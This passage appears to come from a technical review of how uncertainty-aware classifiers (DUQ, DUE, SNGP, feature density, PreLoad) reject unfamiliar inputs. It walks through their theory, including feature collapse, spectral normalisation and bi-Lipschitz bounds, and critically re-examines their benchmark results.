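| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 | 0.944 |
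| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

The researchers report that the best λ for letters was also the best for digits. That is true of 0.05, but 0.5 had the same AUROC on the letters and a lower AUROC on the digits than no penalty. Only the slightly higher accuracy favours 0.05. Choosing λ on a third dataset helps only to the extent that the dataset resembles the inputs the classifier will meet, and the researchers say nobody can count on that.

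For the photographs, they chose λ without unfamiliar data, using the value whose score best separated correct predictions from wrong ones on held-out CIFAR-10 images, as measured by AUROC. That value also worked well on house numbers. They prefer this procedure because suitable unfamiliar examples often don't exist, for instance when a scan shows a new disease. It assumes that a network that recognises its own mistakes also recognises unfamiliar inputs, and one successful case is weak evidence for that.

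### Accuracy, training time and rejection curves

The kernel output alone did not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the softmax network classified 94.1% of the test photographs correctly, and DUQ without the penalty classified 94.2% correctly. With the penalty at λ = 0.5, DUQ fell to 93.2%, which is about 100 more mistakes on 10,000 photographs, a 17% increase. The ensemble of softmax networks reached 95.2%.

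The penalty also slows training, because it requires computing the gradient of the scores with respect to the input and then differentiating that gradient with respect to the weights. One pass through the training data took 21 seconds for softmax, 27 seconds for DUQ without the penalty and 103 seconds with it, almost as long as the 105 seconds for an ensemble of five. Once trained, however, DUQ takes only 25% longer than a single softmax network to make predictions and is about four times faster than the ensemble.

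The researchers also compared the methods on a task closer to deployment than AUROC. They mixed familiar and unfamiliar test images, rejected the most uncertain ones, and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every accepted unfamiliar image as a mistake. An uncertainty score does well only if it is high for both unfamiliar images and misclassified familiar ones. On the mixture of clothing and digits, DUQ beat the ensemble, even though the ensemble classified clothing more accurately (93.6% against 92.4%).

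The two performed very similarly on the mixture of photographs and house numbers. The mixture has about 26,000 house numbers and 10,000 photographs, so a perfect classifier that rejected nothing would have an accuracy of only about 28%, and it would have to reject 72% of the images to remove all the house numbers. Both curves therefore depend on the mixture the testers chose, and a service that rarely sees unfamiliar images would get much less benefit from the same score.

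### Directions that the penalty does not reach

Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative. The penalty controls how quickly the scores change in the steepest direction and has no effect on directions at right angles to it. They concede collapse still seems mathematically possible.

Suppose the two-input network uses the plain kernel with σ = 1, and half of class one's training inputs are at (1.5, 0) and half at (2.5, 0). If both hidden units are multiplied by 1.69, the features are 1.69 max(0, x₁) and 1.69 max(0, −x₁), and the first centroid is at (3.38, 0). Both training inputs then score 0.70. At these inputs, the score changes at a rate of almost exactly 1 as x₁ changes, so the penalty is practically 0. But the features still do not depend on x₂, so (2.5, 1000) also scores 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, class one's acceptance region is the strip 1.30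 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2.70, which is infinitely tall, as it was without the penalty.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input values, but at each training photograph the penalty constrains the slope along only one direction and leaves the 3,071 perpendicular directions free. It also applies only at the training inputs, so it does not directly constrain the feature map in the outermost linear regions, which determine whether the accepted set is bounded. The penalty discourages scores that are flat around the training data, and the experiments show that this often helps further out.

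The researchers also tried two more direct approaches, penalising flatness in every feature and penalising it in every class's score separately. The exact calculation took a lot of computation, so they estimated it from random combinations of the outputs. This gave good maps on two moons, but not consistently, and the results on larger datasets were unsatisfactory. They also tried a network designed to be invertible, so that no two inputs can have the same features. It worked on two moons too, but on images it needed too much memory because no step shrinks the data, and they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from it. They concluded that discarding information is an important part of why these networks classify well.

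### DUQ in later comparisons

DUQ's results on ten classes have held up reasonably well, but it has had serious trouble with more classes. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) compares its test accuracy with that of Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the outputs of many passes through a network with random units switched off in each pass.

| Dataset | Classes | DUQ | Monte Carlo dropout |
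|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.8% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 57.9% | 65.9% |
| Stanford Dogs | 120 | 12.9% | 49.8% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 1.6% | 40.4% |

On CIFAR-10, DUQ also separated photographs from house numbers about as well as an ensemble. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 86.6 out of 100, and the ensemble's was 86.9. On CIFAR-100, DUQ did worse than the ensemble, scoring 64.9 against 75.1.

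The network's 1.6% accuracy on 200 species of bird is about three times chance, so it had hardly learned the task. Its rejection scores on that dataset are therefore weak evidence about kernel outputs in general. The number of classes is probably part of the problem, since DUQ needs a separate weight matrix for each class, a possible difficulty that *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) also raises. But the dogs and birds have far fewer training images per class and finer differences between classes, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

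*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) found that DUQ also did badly on brain signals recorded while people imagined moving. Averaged over the datasets, its detection score was 0.091 below that of softmax confidence and 0.166 below that of Monte Carlo dropout. Only Mukhoti and colleagues' method, which also measures how typical the features are, did similarly badly.

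Some published DUQ results may reflect something other than the method itself. *Beyond a Single Signal* (Ray, 2026) reports an AUROC of exactly 0.5000 for DUQ, with a standard deviation of 0.0000, on every kind of unfamiliar input in three of four datasets. The AUROC of an uninformative score would normally vary slightly around 0.5 from run to run. Getting exactly 0.5 each time suggests that the network gave every input the same score.

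Rounding could cause this. Ray's formula doesn't average the squared distance over the 128 features. If σ were 0.1, a distance of about 1.5 would make the score too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so it would round to 0, and most inputs could end up tied. Ray does not give σ, so this is only a possibility. Ranking inputs by the distance itself would avoid the problem. The description of the method also mentions no gradient penalty, and without one the classifier is closer to the version that did worse than softmax on photographs.

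*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), a study of fetal ultrasound images, includes DUQ among eight methods but describes it as extracting the features of all training images and then fitting a density estimator to them. In the original method, the centroids move during training and the loss shapes the features around them. Such differences can be hard to trace. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe the code for uncertainty methods as scattered across research repositories, with undocumented settings and doubtful reproducibility.

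The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites a 2022 warning by Postels and colleagues that uncertainty estimates from a single deterministic network are sensitive to architecture and training choices. The reruns are consistent with this. Anyone who wants to use DUQ should check that it classifies their own data as accurately as a softmax network before looking at its rejection scores.

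### Pulling features towards class centres

Like DUQ's loss, CenterLoss pulls each input's features towards one point. It is an extra training term for softmax classifiers that grows with the squared distance between an input's features and the centre of its class. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without this term and measured how well each version detected three kinds of unfamiliar image. CenterLoss lowered the mean AUROC from 0.9483 to 0.9366, although it raised accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4%.

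The comparison uses one run of each version. Ray repeated only the version with CenterLoss, from five random starting points, and the last column gives the mean and standard deviation of those runs.

| Unfamiliar images | With CenterLoss, one run | Without, one run | With CenterLoss, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.9163 | 0.9372 | 0.9233 ± 0.0134 |
| 50 classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.8955 | 0.9079 | 0.8930 ± 0.0039 |
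| Random noise | 0.9980 | 1.0000 | 0.9848 ± 0.0213 |
| Mean | 0.9366 | 0.9483 | 0.9337 ± 0.0085 |

On house numbers and noise, the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. On the CIFAR-100 classes, the version without CenterLoss is nearly four standard deviations above the mean of the version with it. This is more convincing, but the version without CenterLoss was run only once, so we don't know how much its results vary.

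The CIFAR-100 figure is also the cleanest of the three. Ray's rejection score comes from a small calibration network that combines a Mahalanobis distance with two other measures. Ray trained this network to tell familiar images from noise and 5,000 SVHN images. The SVHN test used the other 21,032 images, but the detector had already been trained on house numbers labelled as unfamiliar, so comparing it with methods that used no such images is unfair. This matters less for the effect of CenterLoss, because both versions had the same calibration.

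Calibrating on SVHN may not have helped much. When Ray trained the calibration network on noise alone, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.9222, slightly higher than the 0.9163 in the matching run with SVHN images. Ray's text reports a fall to 0.8914, but that figure is for the CIFAR-100 classes.

Ray suggests that very tight clusters compress the space between classes, where unfamiliar inputs could otherwise stand out. Ray also suggests that they make the Mahalanobis distance unreliable because the features hardly vary in some directions. Only the second explanation is specific to that distance. DUQ does not estimate how features vary, so its poor result without the gradient penalty probably has more to do with unfamiliar inputs landing near the centroids.

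*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) notes that tight clusters can also help, because they separate the classes strongly. Suppose training reduces the typical distance of familiar features from their centroid from 0.1 to 0.05. We can then halve the acceptance radius, which makes an unfamiliar input that stays at a distance of 0.15 easier to reject. If the same training moves that unfamiliar input to a distance of 0.04, no radius can reject it without rejecting most familiar inputs.

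## Gaussian-process outputs on constrained and unconstrained features

In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues replaced DUQ's centroids with a Gaussian process, which can use many reference points and has a formula for its own uncertainty. They called the resulting classifier deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE). They also replaced DUQ's gradient penalty with constraints on the network's layers, so that different inputs should keep different features.

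### Returning to the prior

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Before it has any data, its value at every point z of feature space follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. The correlation between its values at two points z and z′ is the Gaussian kernel

exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²)

so nearby points have almost equal values and distant points have unrelated ones.

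Training data narrow this distribution. Let R be the kernel matrix, which holds the kernel values between every pair of training inputs, and let r hold the kernel values between z and each training input. Let y be the list of training values and δ the variance of their noise, as a fraction of v. The prediction at z then has

mean = rᵀ(R + δI)⁻¹y

variance = v(1 − rᵀ(R + δI)⁻¹r)

where I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels, like the logits in Hein and colleagues' kernel theorem. Far from all the training features, every entry of r is close to 0, so the mean returns to 0 and the variance to v. These starting values are the prior.

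For example, take a single training input with value 1, and set v = 1, σ = 1 and δ = 0.01. The variance is 0.01 at the training input, 0.64 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. The mean at these points is 0.99, 0.60 and 0.13.

DUE uses one GP per class, which gives a distribution over logits instead of a single set. It draws 32 sets of logits, applies a softmax to each set and averages the results. Close to the training features, the draws agree. Far from them, if the classes have the same prior, no class is more likely than another to get the largest logit, and the average approaches 1/K for each of the K classes.

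DUE learns a constant mean for each class, so the classes can have different priors. With two classes, a prior variance of 1 and constants that differ by 3, the confidence far from the data is about 0.9. Constant terms cause the same problem in kernel networks. Large differences between the constants are unlikely in the experiments below, because the classes have equal numbers of training images.

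An exact GP has to invert the matrix R + δI, and the computation required grows with the cube of the number of training inputs. DUE avoids this by representing the training set with inducing points, a small set of points in feature space whose positions can change during training. Ten were enough for CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 95.6% with ten and 95.5% with 1,000. One pass through the data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for a softmax output.

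A GP approximation that takes less compute may no longer return to the prior far from the data. SNGP (Liu et al., 2020) replaces the kernel with a fixed number of random cosine functions, which turns the GP into a linear model with uncertain weights. Cosines don't fade with distance, so once there are enough data to determine the weights, the model's uncertainty is low everywhere. Van Amersfoort et al. showed this on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was high after 1,000 training points, but after a million it was as low there as next to the data. DUE's uncertainty in the gap was similar at both dataset sizes.

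Both methods apply a GP to the network's features, so on the two-input network from the earlier cases the GP is still exactly as certain at (2, 1000) as at (2, 0).

### How the training objective rewards collapse

Combining a GP with a learned feature map, a technique known as deep kernel learning, usually means training both on the marginal likelihood. This is the probability that the GP assigns to the training values before seeing them. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

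−½ log|v(R + δI)| − ½ yᵀ(v(R + δI))⁻¹y

where |·| is the determinant. The first term is a complexity penalty and the second measures the fit to the data.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that this objective leads to collapse. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

v = yᵀ(R + δI)⁻¹y / N

for N training inputs, and with this v the second term equals −N/2 whatever the features are. The rest of the objective is

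−(N/2) log v − ½ log|R + δI|

The network can therefore raise the objective by making the determinant small. If two training inputs have the same features, two rows of R are identical and its determinant is 0. If training also drives the noise δ to 0, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and the objective grows without limit. They add that a real network's limited capacity prevents this extreme.

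The best v also depends on the features, but the argument treats v as fixed. Two training inputs are enough to show the effect. Let ρ be the kernel value between them and δ = 0.01. If both inputs have the value 1, the remaining objective is ½ log((1 + ρ + δ) / (1 − ρ + δ)). If one has the value 1 and the other −1, the objective has the opposite sign.

| Kernel value ρ between the two inputs | Objective, equal values | Objective, opposite values |
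|---|---|---|
| 0 (far apart) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 0.9 | 1.43 | −1.43 |
| 1 (same features) | 2.65 | −2.65 |

The determinant alone would reward merging any two inputs. With the best v included, the objective rewards merging inputs with the same value and penalises merging inputs with different values. DUQ's loss does something similar when it pulls each class towards its centroid.

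The proof covers only training inputs. The paper's abstract also claims that the objective pushes "far-away" inputs onto the features of training inputs, which the proof does not show. The missing step is plausible, because a network that merges training inputs of one class becomes insensitive to whatever distinguishes them and may then ignore the same differences in unfamiliar inputs. The derivation also assumes numerical values with Gaussian noise, while DUE classifies with a softmax, so for classifiers it is better read as an explanation of the tendency than as a proof.

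### A bound from residual connections

Residual networks consist of blocks that add their input back to their output:

f(x) = x + g(x)

where g is a short stack of layers. If g changes more slowly than its input, it can never cancel x completely, and so two different inputs cannot come out the same. Spectral normalisation is a way of slowing g down.

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Spectral normalisation estimates this norm at every training step and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a chosen limit. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the most that g can stretch any distance is the product of the limits of its layers. Call this product L:

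‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

The outputs of the block for two inputs differ by (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y)). The second part has a length of at most L‖x − y‖ and can shorten the first by no more than that, so

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≥ ‖x − y‖ − ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≥ (1 − L)‖x − y‖

The second part can also lengthen the first by at most the same amount, so the upper limit is (1 + L)‖x − y‖. If L is below 1, both factors are positive and the block is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it neither shrinks nor stretches distances by more than fixed factors.

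The limit on stretching prevents collapse only because of the residual connection. Without the added input x, a weight matrix of zeros would satisfy any limit and send every input to the same point.

If the feature map keeps every distance at no less than a > 0 times its original size, a kernel output accepts only a bounded region of inputs instead of the infinite strip. With σ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the accepted features of one class lie in a ball of radius 1.18, so they are at most 2.36 apart, and the inputs are at most 2.36/a apart. For a single block with L = 0.5, a is 0.5 and this limit is 4.7. The features of (2, 1000) are then at least 500 away from those of (2, 0), so the kernel score of (2, 1000) is practically 0 if the features of (2, 0) are at the centroid.

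The factors of successive blocks multiply, which weakens the guarantee quickly. For their small experiments, van Amersfoort and colleagues used four residual layers with a limit of 0.95 each. The lower factors multiply to 0.05⁴, or about 0.000006, so the bound alone would allow accepted inputs about 380,000 apart. A trained network will rarely be near this worst case, because every block would have to shrink the same difference as much as it can. Its good behaviour therefore depends on what it has learned as well as on the bound.

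### Two clouds, with and without the constraint

The 2021 picture also shows a second network, trained with residual connections and spectral normalisation on the same two clouds of points. The unconstrained network had squeezed the clouds onto a line, but this one kept the grid of unrelated points spread out around the two classes, with roughly the same relative distances as in the plane. The marked unrelated point no longer landed on a class.

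The two moons experiment showed a similar contrast. A GP on an ordinary fully connected network had low uncertainty even far from the crescents. On a constrained residual network, its uncertainty was low on the crescents and high between and around them. As in the DUQ experiments, the results are coloured maps without scores at specific distances. The bound can hold in these networks because the features never have fewer coordinates than the input (the first layer expands 2 coordinates to 128).

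### Photographs against house numbers

In their image experiment, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two earlier kinds of deep kernel learning, SV-DKL (2016) and GPDNN (2017), on CIFAR-10 and measured how well their uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers. SV-DKL places its inducing points on a fixed grid, while those in GPDNN can move freely. GPDNN with the constraint and a simpler training procedure is essentially DUE.

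| GP output | AUROC, unconstrained network | AUROC, constrained network | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 | 93.7% | 95.6% |

They concluded that constraints on the feature map are crucial for good uncertainty in deep kernel learning. However, the networks differ in more than the constraint. The unconstrained one is VGG-19, an older design that stacks convolutions without residual connections. The constrained one is a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many channels per layer, and is about two percentage points more accurate. Isolating the effect of spectral normalisation would require the same Wide ResNet trained with a GP output and no constraint, a network the comparison does not include.

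SV-DKL's score of 0.498, no better than chance, needs separate caution. The missing constraint cannot fully explain it, because VGG-19 with the GPDNN output reached 0.876 without that constraint. The standard error of the 0.498 across five runs was 0.001, about what a random score would produce on test sets of this size. Partly overlapping features would probably have given more varied results. SV-DKL normally trains in two phases with batches of 5,000 images, but here the researchers trained it in one phase with DUE's settings, which may not have suited it on this network.

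The gain is much smaller in a comparison on the same Wide ResNet. A softmax output without spectral normalisation reached 0.932, SNGP and DUQ both reached 0.940, DUE 0.958 and an ensemble of five softmax networks 0.967. The standard errors were between 0.003 and 0.008, so DUE's advantage over softmax is probably real. It could come from the GP, the constraint or both. DUE's accuracy was 95.6%, against 96.2% for softmax.

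Another experiment is closer to rejection. DUE used about 750 records from an infant health programme to predict how much each child would benefit from a treatment, and it passed the 10% of cases with the most uncertain predictions to an expert. The typical error on the remaining cases was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when it passed on a random 10%. For an ensemble of five networks, the errors were 0.76 and 1.14. The theory fits this problem better than it fits images, because the inputs are short records and the residual layers all have 200 units. But the experiment did not test DUE without the constraint, so it is evidence only for the method as a whole.

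### Why image networks break the bound

Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that the bound does not apply to the image networks used in this work. Van Amersfoort was one of them, so the objection comes partly from the group that developed the method.

The bound requires a block's input and output to have the same number of coordinates, since otherwise x cannot simply be added to g(x). But image networks shrink the image as they go, and the Wide ResNet reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph to 640 features. Smith and colleagues prove that no function to a space with fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz. A bi-Lipschitz function is continuous and never sends two different inputs to the same output, and Brouwer's invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, rules out such a function when the output space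 has fewer dimensions.

They also describe how to find inputs that collapse. Near a given photograph, the network is approximately linear, with a matrix of 640 rows and 3,072 columns, so at least 2,432 independent directions leave the features unchanged to a first approximation. A small step of length ε in one of them changes the features by an amount proportional to ε². Taking C/ε such steps, each in a new direction that doesn't undo the earlier steps, moves the photograph a distance of about C but changes the features only in proportion to Cε. Smaller steps make this change as small as desired.

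The topological theorem also covers the interior of the cube of valid images, so some different valid images have identical features. It doesn't determine how different those images are, whether anyone would ever encounter them, or how the network treats ordinary unfamiliar photographs. The accepted set can still be bounded, because a single feature that grows in every direction can be enough to bound it.

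The second departure from the theory is the limit itself. The bound needs L below 1, but researchers usually set the limit between 3 and 6. DUE uses 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. A block with one input shows what can go wrong at 3:

f(x) = x − 3 max(0, x)

This function rises with slope 1 up to x = 0 and then falls with slope −2. It maps both −2 and 1 to −2, so it folds the line onto itself even though it has a residual connection and stays within the limit.

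Batch normalisation needs its own limit because it can stretch distances too. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured stretch factors of up to about 12 in trained networks, and 95% of the factors were above 1. SNGP limited only the convolutions, and DUE extends the limit to batch normalisation layers. This makes the upper bound valid but does not restore the lower bound.

### Low frequencies

Since these classifiers still do well on benchmarks, Smith and colleagues looked for a weaker property that might still hold after the shrinking. They describe an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies form the broad patches of light and dark, and high frequencies form the fine texture.

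The downsampling layers in a residual network are equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by dropping pixels, usually every second one. A row of pixels that alternates between 1 and 0 then becomes indistinguishable from a plain white row, because keeping every second pixel leaves only 1s in both. Slow changes in brightness survive because the remaining pixels still show them. A network that halves the resolution twice keeps the frequencies that an image a quarter as wide and high (8 by 8 pixels for CIFAR-10) can represent.

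They prove that a residual block with L below 1 keeps the low-frequency distance between two images at no less than a fixed fraction of its original size. The proof follows the same steps as the ordinary bound, applied only to the low frequencies. A convolution scales each frequency separately, but a ReLU can mix frequencies because it multiplies the image by a pattern of zeros and ones. To limit this mixing, the proof assumes that the difference between the two images is mostly low-frequency, in the sense that no other band of the same width contains more of it. This assumption has to hold for both the inputs and the feature maps inside the network.

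The theorem's assumption often fails. In tests on pairs of FashionMNIST images, it held for 86% of the inputs but only 18% to 54% of the feature maps, depending on the layer. The theorem's conclusion held much more often. With limits below 1, g shrank the low-frequency distance for every pair tested on all three datasets. With higher limits or none, the researchers found some violations on the two greyscale datasets, where the worst result was 55% of pairs in the first block of a digit network.

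On CIFAR-10, however, they found no violations, even in the network without spectral normalisation. The analysis may therefore explain why residual networks in general keep ordinary photographs apart, but it gives little reason to expect spectral normalisation to help. Their detection results are consistent with this.

| Limit on the spectral norm | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC against house numbers | AUROC against CIFAR-100 |
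|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.5% | 0.935 | 0.869 |
| 0.99 | 94.9% | 0.933 | 0.873 |
| 3 | 95.8% | 0.941 | 0.897 |
| 6 | 95.5% | 0.930 | 0.892 |
| 9 | 95.6% | 0.923 | 0.897 |
| None | 95.5% | 0.956 | 0.902 |

The network without a limit had the highest AUROC on both sets of unfamiliar images. On house numbers, the differences are within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, the networks with limits below 1, which come closest to satisfying the theory, scored about 0.03 lower, a larger gap than the variation between runs.

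The researchers also searched for collapsing images by changing a photograph in random directions while trying to keep its features the same. They easily found examples, including some with only low-frequency changes, which the theorem would rule out if its assumption held. When they enforced the assumption by blurring the feature maps after every block, they could no longer find low-frequency examples, but the network lost a lot of accuracy.

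The analysis also stops at the last feature map. A Wide ResNet then averages each channel over the whole map to get its 640 features. Two photographs that differ in their broad layout could therefore still get similar features, unless the earlier layers have turned that difference into different channel averages.

### Feature density

Mukhoti and colleagues ask whether the special output layer is needed. They train an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalisation, then fit a normal distribution to the features of each class, with a separate mean and covariance for each. The rejection score is the density of an input's features under these distributions, summed over the classes and weighted by class frequency. Like a kernel score, the density falls towards 0 with distance from the class means, so the accepted region is bounded in feature space. They still use the softmax to choose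 the class and to identify ambiguous inputs.

They train the same network with and without spectral normalisation, a comparison missing from the DUE experiment. The figures below are averages over 25 runs, and every classifier uses feature density as its score.

| Network | Training data | Unfamiliar images | AUROC without spectral normalisation | AUROC with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.961 | 0.979 |
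| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.781 | 0.831 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.893 | 0.896 |

Spectral normalisation improved two of the four Wide ResNet results, by 0.018 and 0.050, and had little or no effect on the other two. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, changing from VGG-16 to a Wide ResNet without spectral normalisation added 0.068, nearly four times as much as then adding spectral normalisation. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that the residual connections, which make features sensitive to the input, matter more than the limit on stretching. This is reasonable, but the Wide ResNet is also larger and more accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the residual connections.

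The softmax scores in the same experiments are harder to reconcile with distance preservation. For the networks trained on CIFAR-100, spectral normalisation raised the AUROC of softmax entropy on house numbers from 0.774 to 0.854, while that of feature density stayed at 0.875. Softmax entropy doesn't measure distance from the training data, but it gained the most. Spectral normalisation also raised accuracy slightly, from 80.3% to 81.0%, and it may improve the classifier in a general way that has little to do with distances.

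In a much harder test, classifiers trained on ImageNet were shown photographs of objects outside its classes. Feature density scored 0.594 and 0.632 on two residual networks and 0.517 on VGG-16, while softmax entropy was at chance on all three. The architecture again mattered, but none of these scores is high enough for a useful threshold.

### Gradual shift and street scenes

House numbers look very different from photographs of animals and vehicles, but in deployment, inputs often change gradually, as when a camera gets dirty or the light fades, and a classifier makes more mistakes even though the classes are the same. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* whether single-network methods detect this.

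Calibration normally means that, for example, 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Several of these methods don't output probabilities, so Postels and colleagues use the term in a weaker sense and only check whether the score ranks correct predictions as more certain than wrong ones. The AUROCs in the table below therefore compare correct predictions with wrong ones, not familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones.

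For image classification, they applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, to the CIFAR test images at five levels of severity. They also tested semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. They applied the same corruptions to the Cityscapes images, which show real street scenes. The CARLA images come from a driving simulator, where they lowered the sun from midday to below the horizon and increased the rain.

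| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Feature density | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

Feature density was the worst method in every column. On the simulated drives it was slightly worse than chance, so wrongly labelled pixels tended to have more typical features than correctly labelled ones. SNGP also uses spectral normalisation, but it did much better because its score comes from the predicted class probabilities. Postels and colleagues report that SNGP was the only single-network method that consistently beat softmax entropy. But the two were level on the simulated drives.

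The result for feature density is a little unfair to Mukhoti and colleagues, who designed the density to detect unfamiliar inputs and used softmax entropy to catch mistakes on familiar ones. An input can have very typical features and still lie on the border between two classes. A rejection rule based on density alone will probably miss such errors, and the driving results suggest that it could miss many of them after sunset.

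Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the constraints on networks trained on handwritten digits, and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. If distance preservation were the reason for good uncertainty estimates, a stronger constraint should help, at least up to a point. Only one method clearly benefited, and it trains the network to reconstruct its input from its features, without using distances. For DUQ, a stronger gradient penalty was correlated with worse results (−0.83).

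They suspect that the distance itself causes the problem, because straight-line distance between images means little. The shifted-digit example supports this. A feature map that preserved pixel distances would keep the 7 closer to the original 1 than the shifted 1 is, but a good classifier has to reverse that order. A network therefore cannot both preserve pixel distances closely and classify well, and the high spectral norm limits that researchers choose are probably a compromise.

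### Deep kernels in 2026

Deep kernels still use residual connections with spectral normalisation, sometimes for purposes other than rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, use them in a regression model that predicts thousands of related quantities at once, for instance in climate modelling. They cite the collapse of unconstrained features as a known problem, but they apply the constraint mainly because deep kernels overfit.

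They state the upper bound. A residual network with l layers, each with a spectral norm of at most c, stretches distances by a factor of at most (1 + c)^l, which is about 25 for five layers with c = 0.9. Jiang and colleagues report that choosing c well matters for accuracy on new data. This supports using spectral normalisation to keep a function smooth, which is a separate benefit from keeping unfamiliar inputs away from familiar features.

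## Limiting far-away confidence without class centroids

Kernel and Gaussian-process outputs can reject an input only if the feature map keeps it apart from the training data. Some researchers kept the ordinary logits and tried to limit confidence far from the data with other methods, such as adding an output class, training on noise, or treating the weights as uncertain. Khanna and colleagues instead put kernels in every layer.

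### An extra class with a squared logit

A classifier can have an extra output for "none of these classes", trained on a large collection of unrelated images. If this output's logit is an affine function of the features, Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to it as to any other class. Along some rays its logit has the largest slope and eventually exceeds the others, while along other rays the logit of a familiar class does.

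Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, gave the extra class a logit that grows faster than the rest:

f₀ = q₁z₁² + q₂z₂² + … + qₙzₙ² + b₀

Here z₁, …, zₙ are the features and every weight qᵢ is positive. The other logits stay affine in the features. The classifier, called PreLoad, rejects an input when the extra class has the highest probability, so it needs no threshold.

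If q is the smallest of the weights, f₀ is at least q‖z‖² + b₀, while the logit of class k is at most ‖wₖ‖‖z‖ + bₖ. Once the features are long enough, the quadratic term overtakes every linear one. Completing the square shows where this happens. Class k beats the extra class only if

Σ qᵢ (zᵢ − wₖᵢ/2qᵢ)² ≤ bₖ − b₀ + Σ wₖᵢ²/4qᵢ

This region is an ellipsoid in feature space, centred on the point with coordinates wₖᵢ/2qᵢ. PreLoad stores no centroids, but its weights determine a centre for each class and a bounded region around it.

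Rashid and colleagues prove two theorems about an input scaled up along a ray by a factor α. For any feature map, the probability of a familiar class cannot tend to 1. For a ReLU feature map, the probability of the extra class tends to 1 along almost every ray. In the second proof, the features eventually take the form αu + d, so the extra class's logit f₀ grows like α² and the other logits grow at most like α.

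The second theorem assumes that the feature map's matrix M has no identical rows in any linear region. This assumption is much stronger for features than for logits, because each inactive unit gives M a row of zeros, so two inactive units violate it. But the proof only requires the features to grow, which they do along almost every ray if M is not zero.

On a ray where the features stay constant, that step fails. Give the two-input network the logits

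f₁ = z₁, f₂ = z₂ and f₀ = 0.5z₁² + 0.5z₂² − 4

At (2, 0) the logits are 2, 0 and −2, and class one has a probability of 0.867. At (10, 0) they are 10, 0 and 46, so the extra class has by far the highest probability. At (2, 1000) the logits are the same as at (2, 0), so class one again has a probability of 0.867. The classifier accepts every input with x₁ between −4 and 4, whatever x₂ is.

An outer region with constant features is worse, because it has volume. If the features are max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂) and the three logits have constant terms 3, 0 and −4, every point in the lower-left quadrant gets a probability of 0.952 for class one. This doesn't contradict the first theorem, which only guarantees a limit below 1.

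Layer normalisation also removes the protection, because it makes the squared features sum to n for every input. With equal weights qᵢ, the extra logit is then the same everywhere.

Rashid and colleagues trained PreLoad's extra class on 300,000 random images. They tested the method on noise images that were either multiplied by 10,000 or moved a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, PreLoad accepted none of the far-away inputs on any of five datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues' feature density method also accepted none, while ordinary softmax networks accepted over 99%.

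An extra class with an affine logit gave erratic results. For CIFAR-10 it accepted 20% of the scaled noise, with a standard error of 20 percentage points over five runs. This would happen if one run accepted all the noise and the other four accepted none, as the theorem for affine logits would suggest.

The next table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images with normal pixel values that were accepted, averaged over six test sets, two of which are noise.

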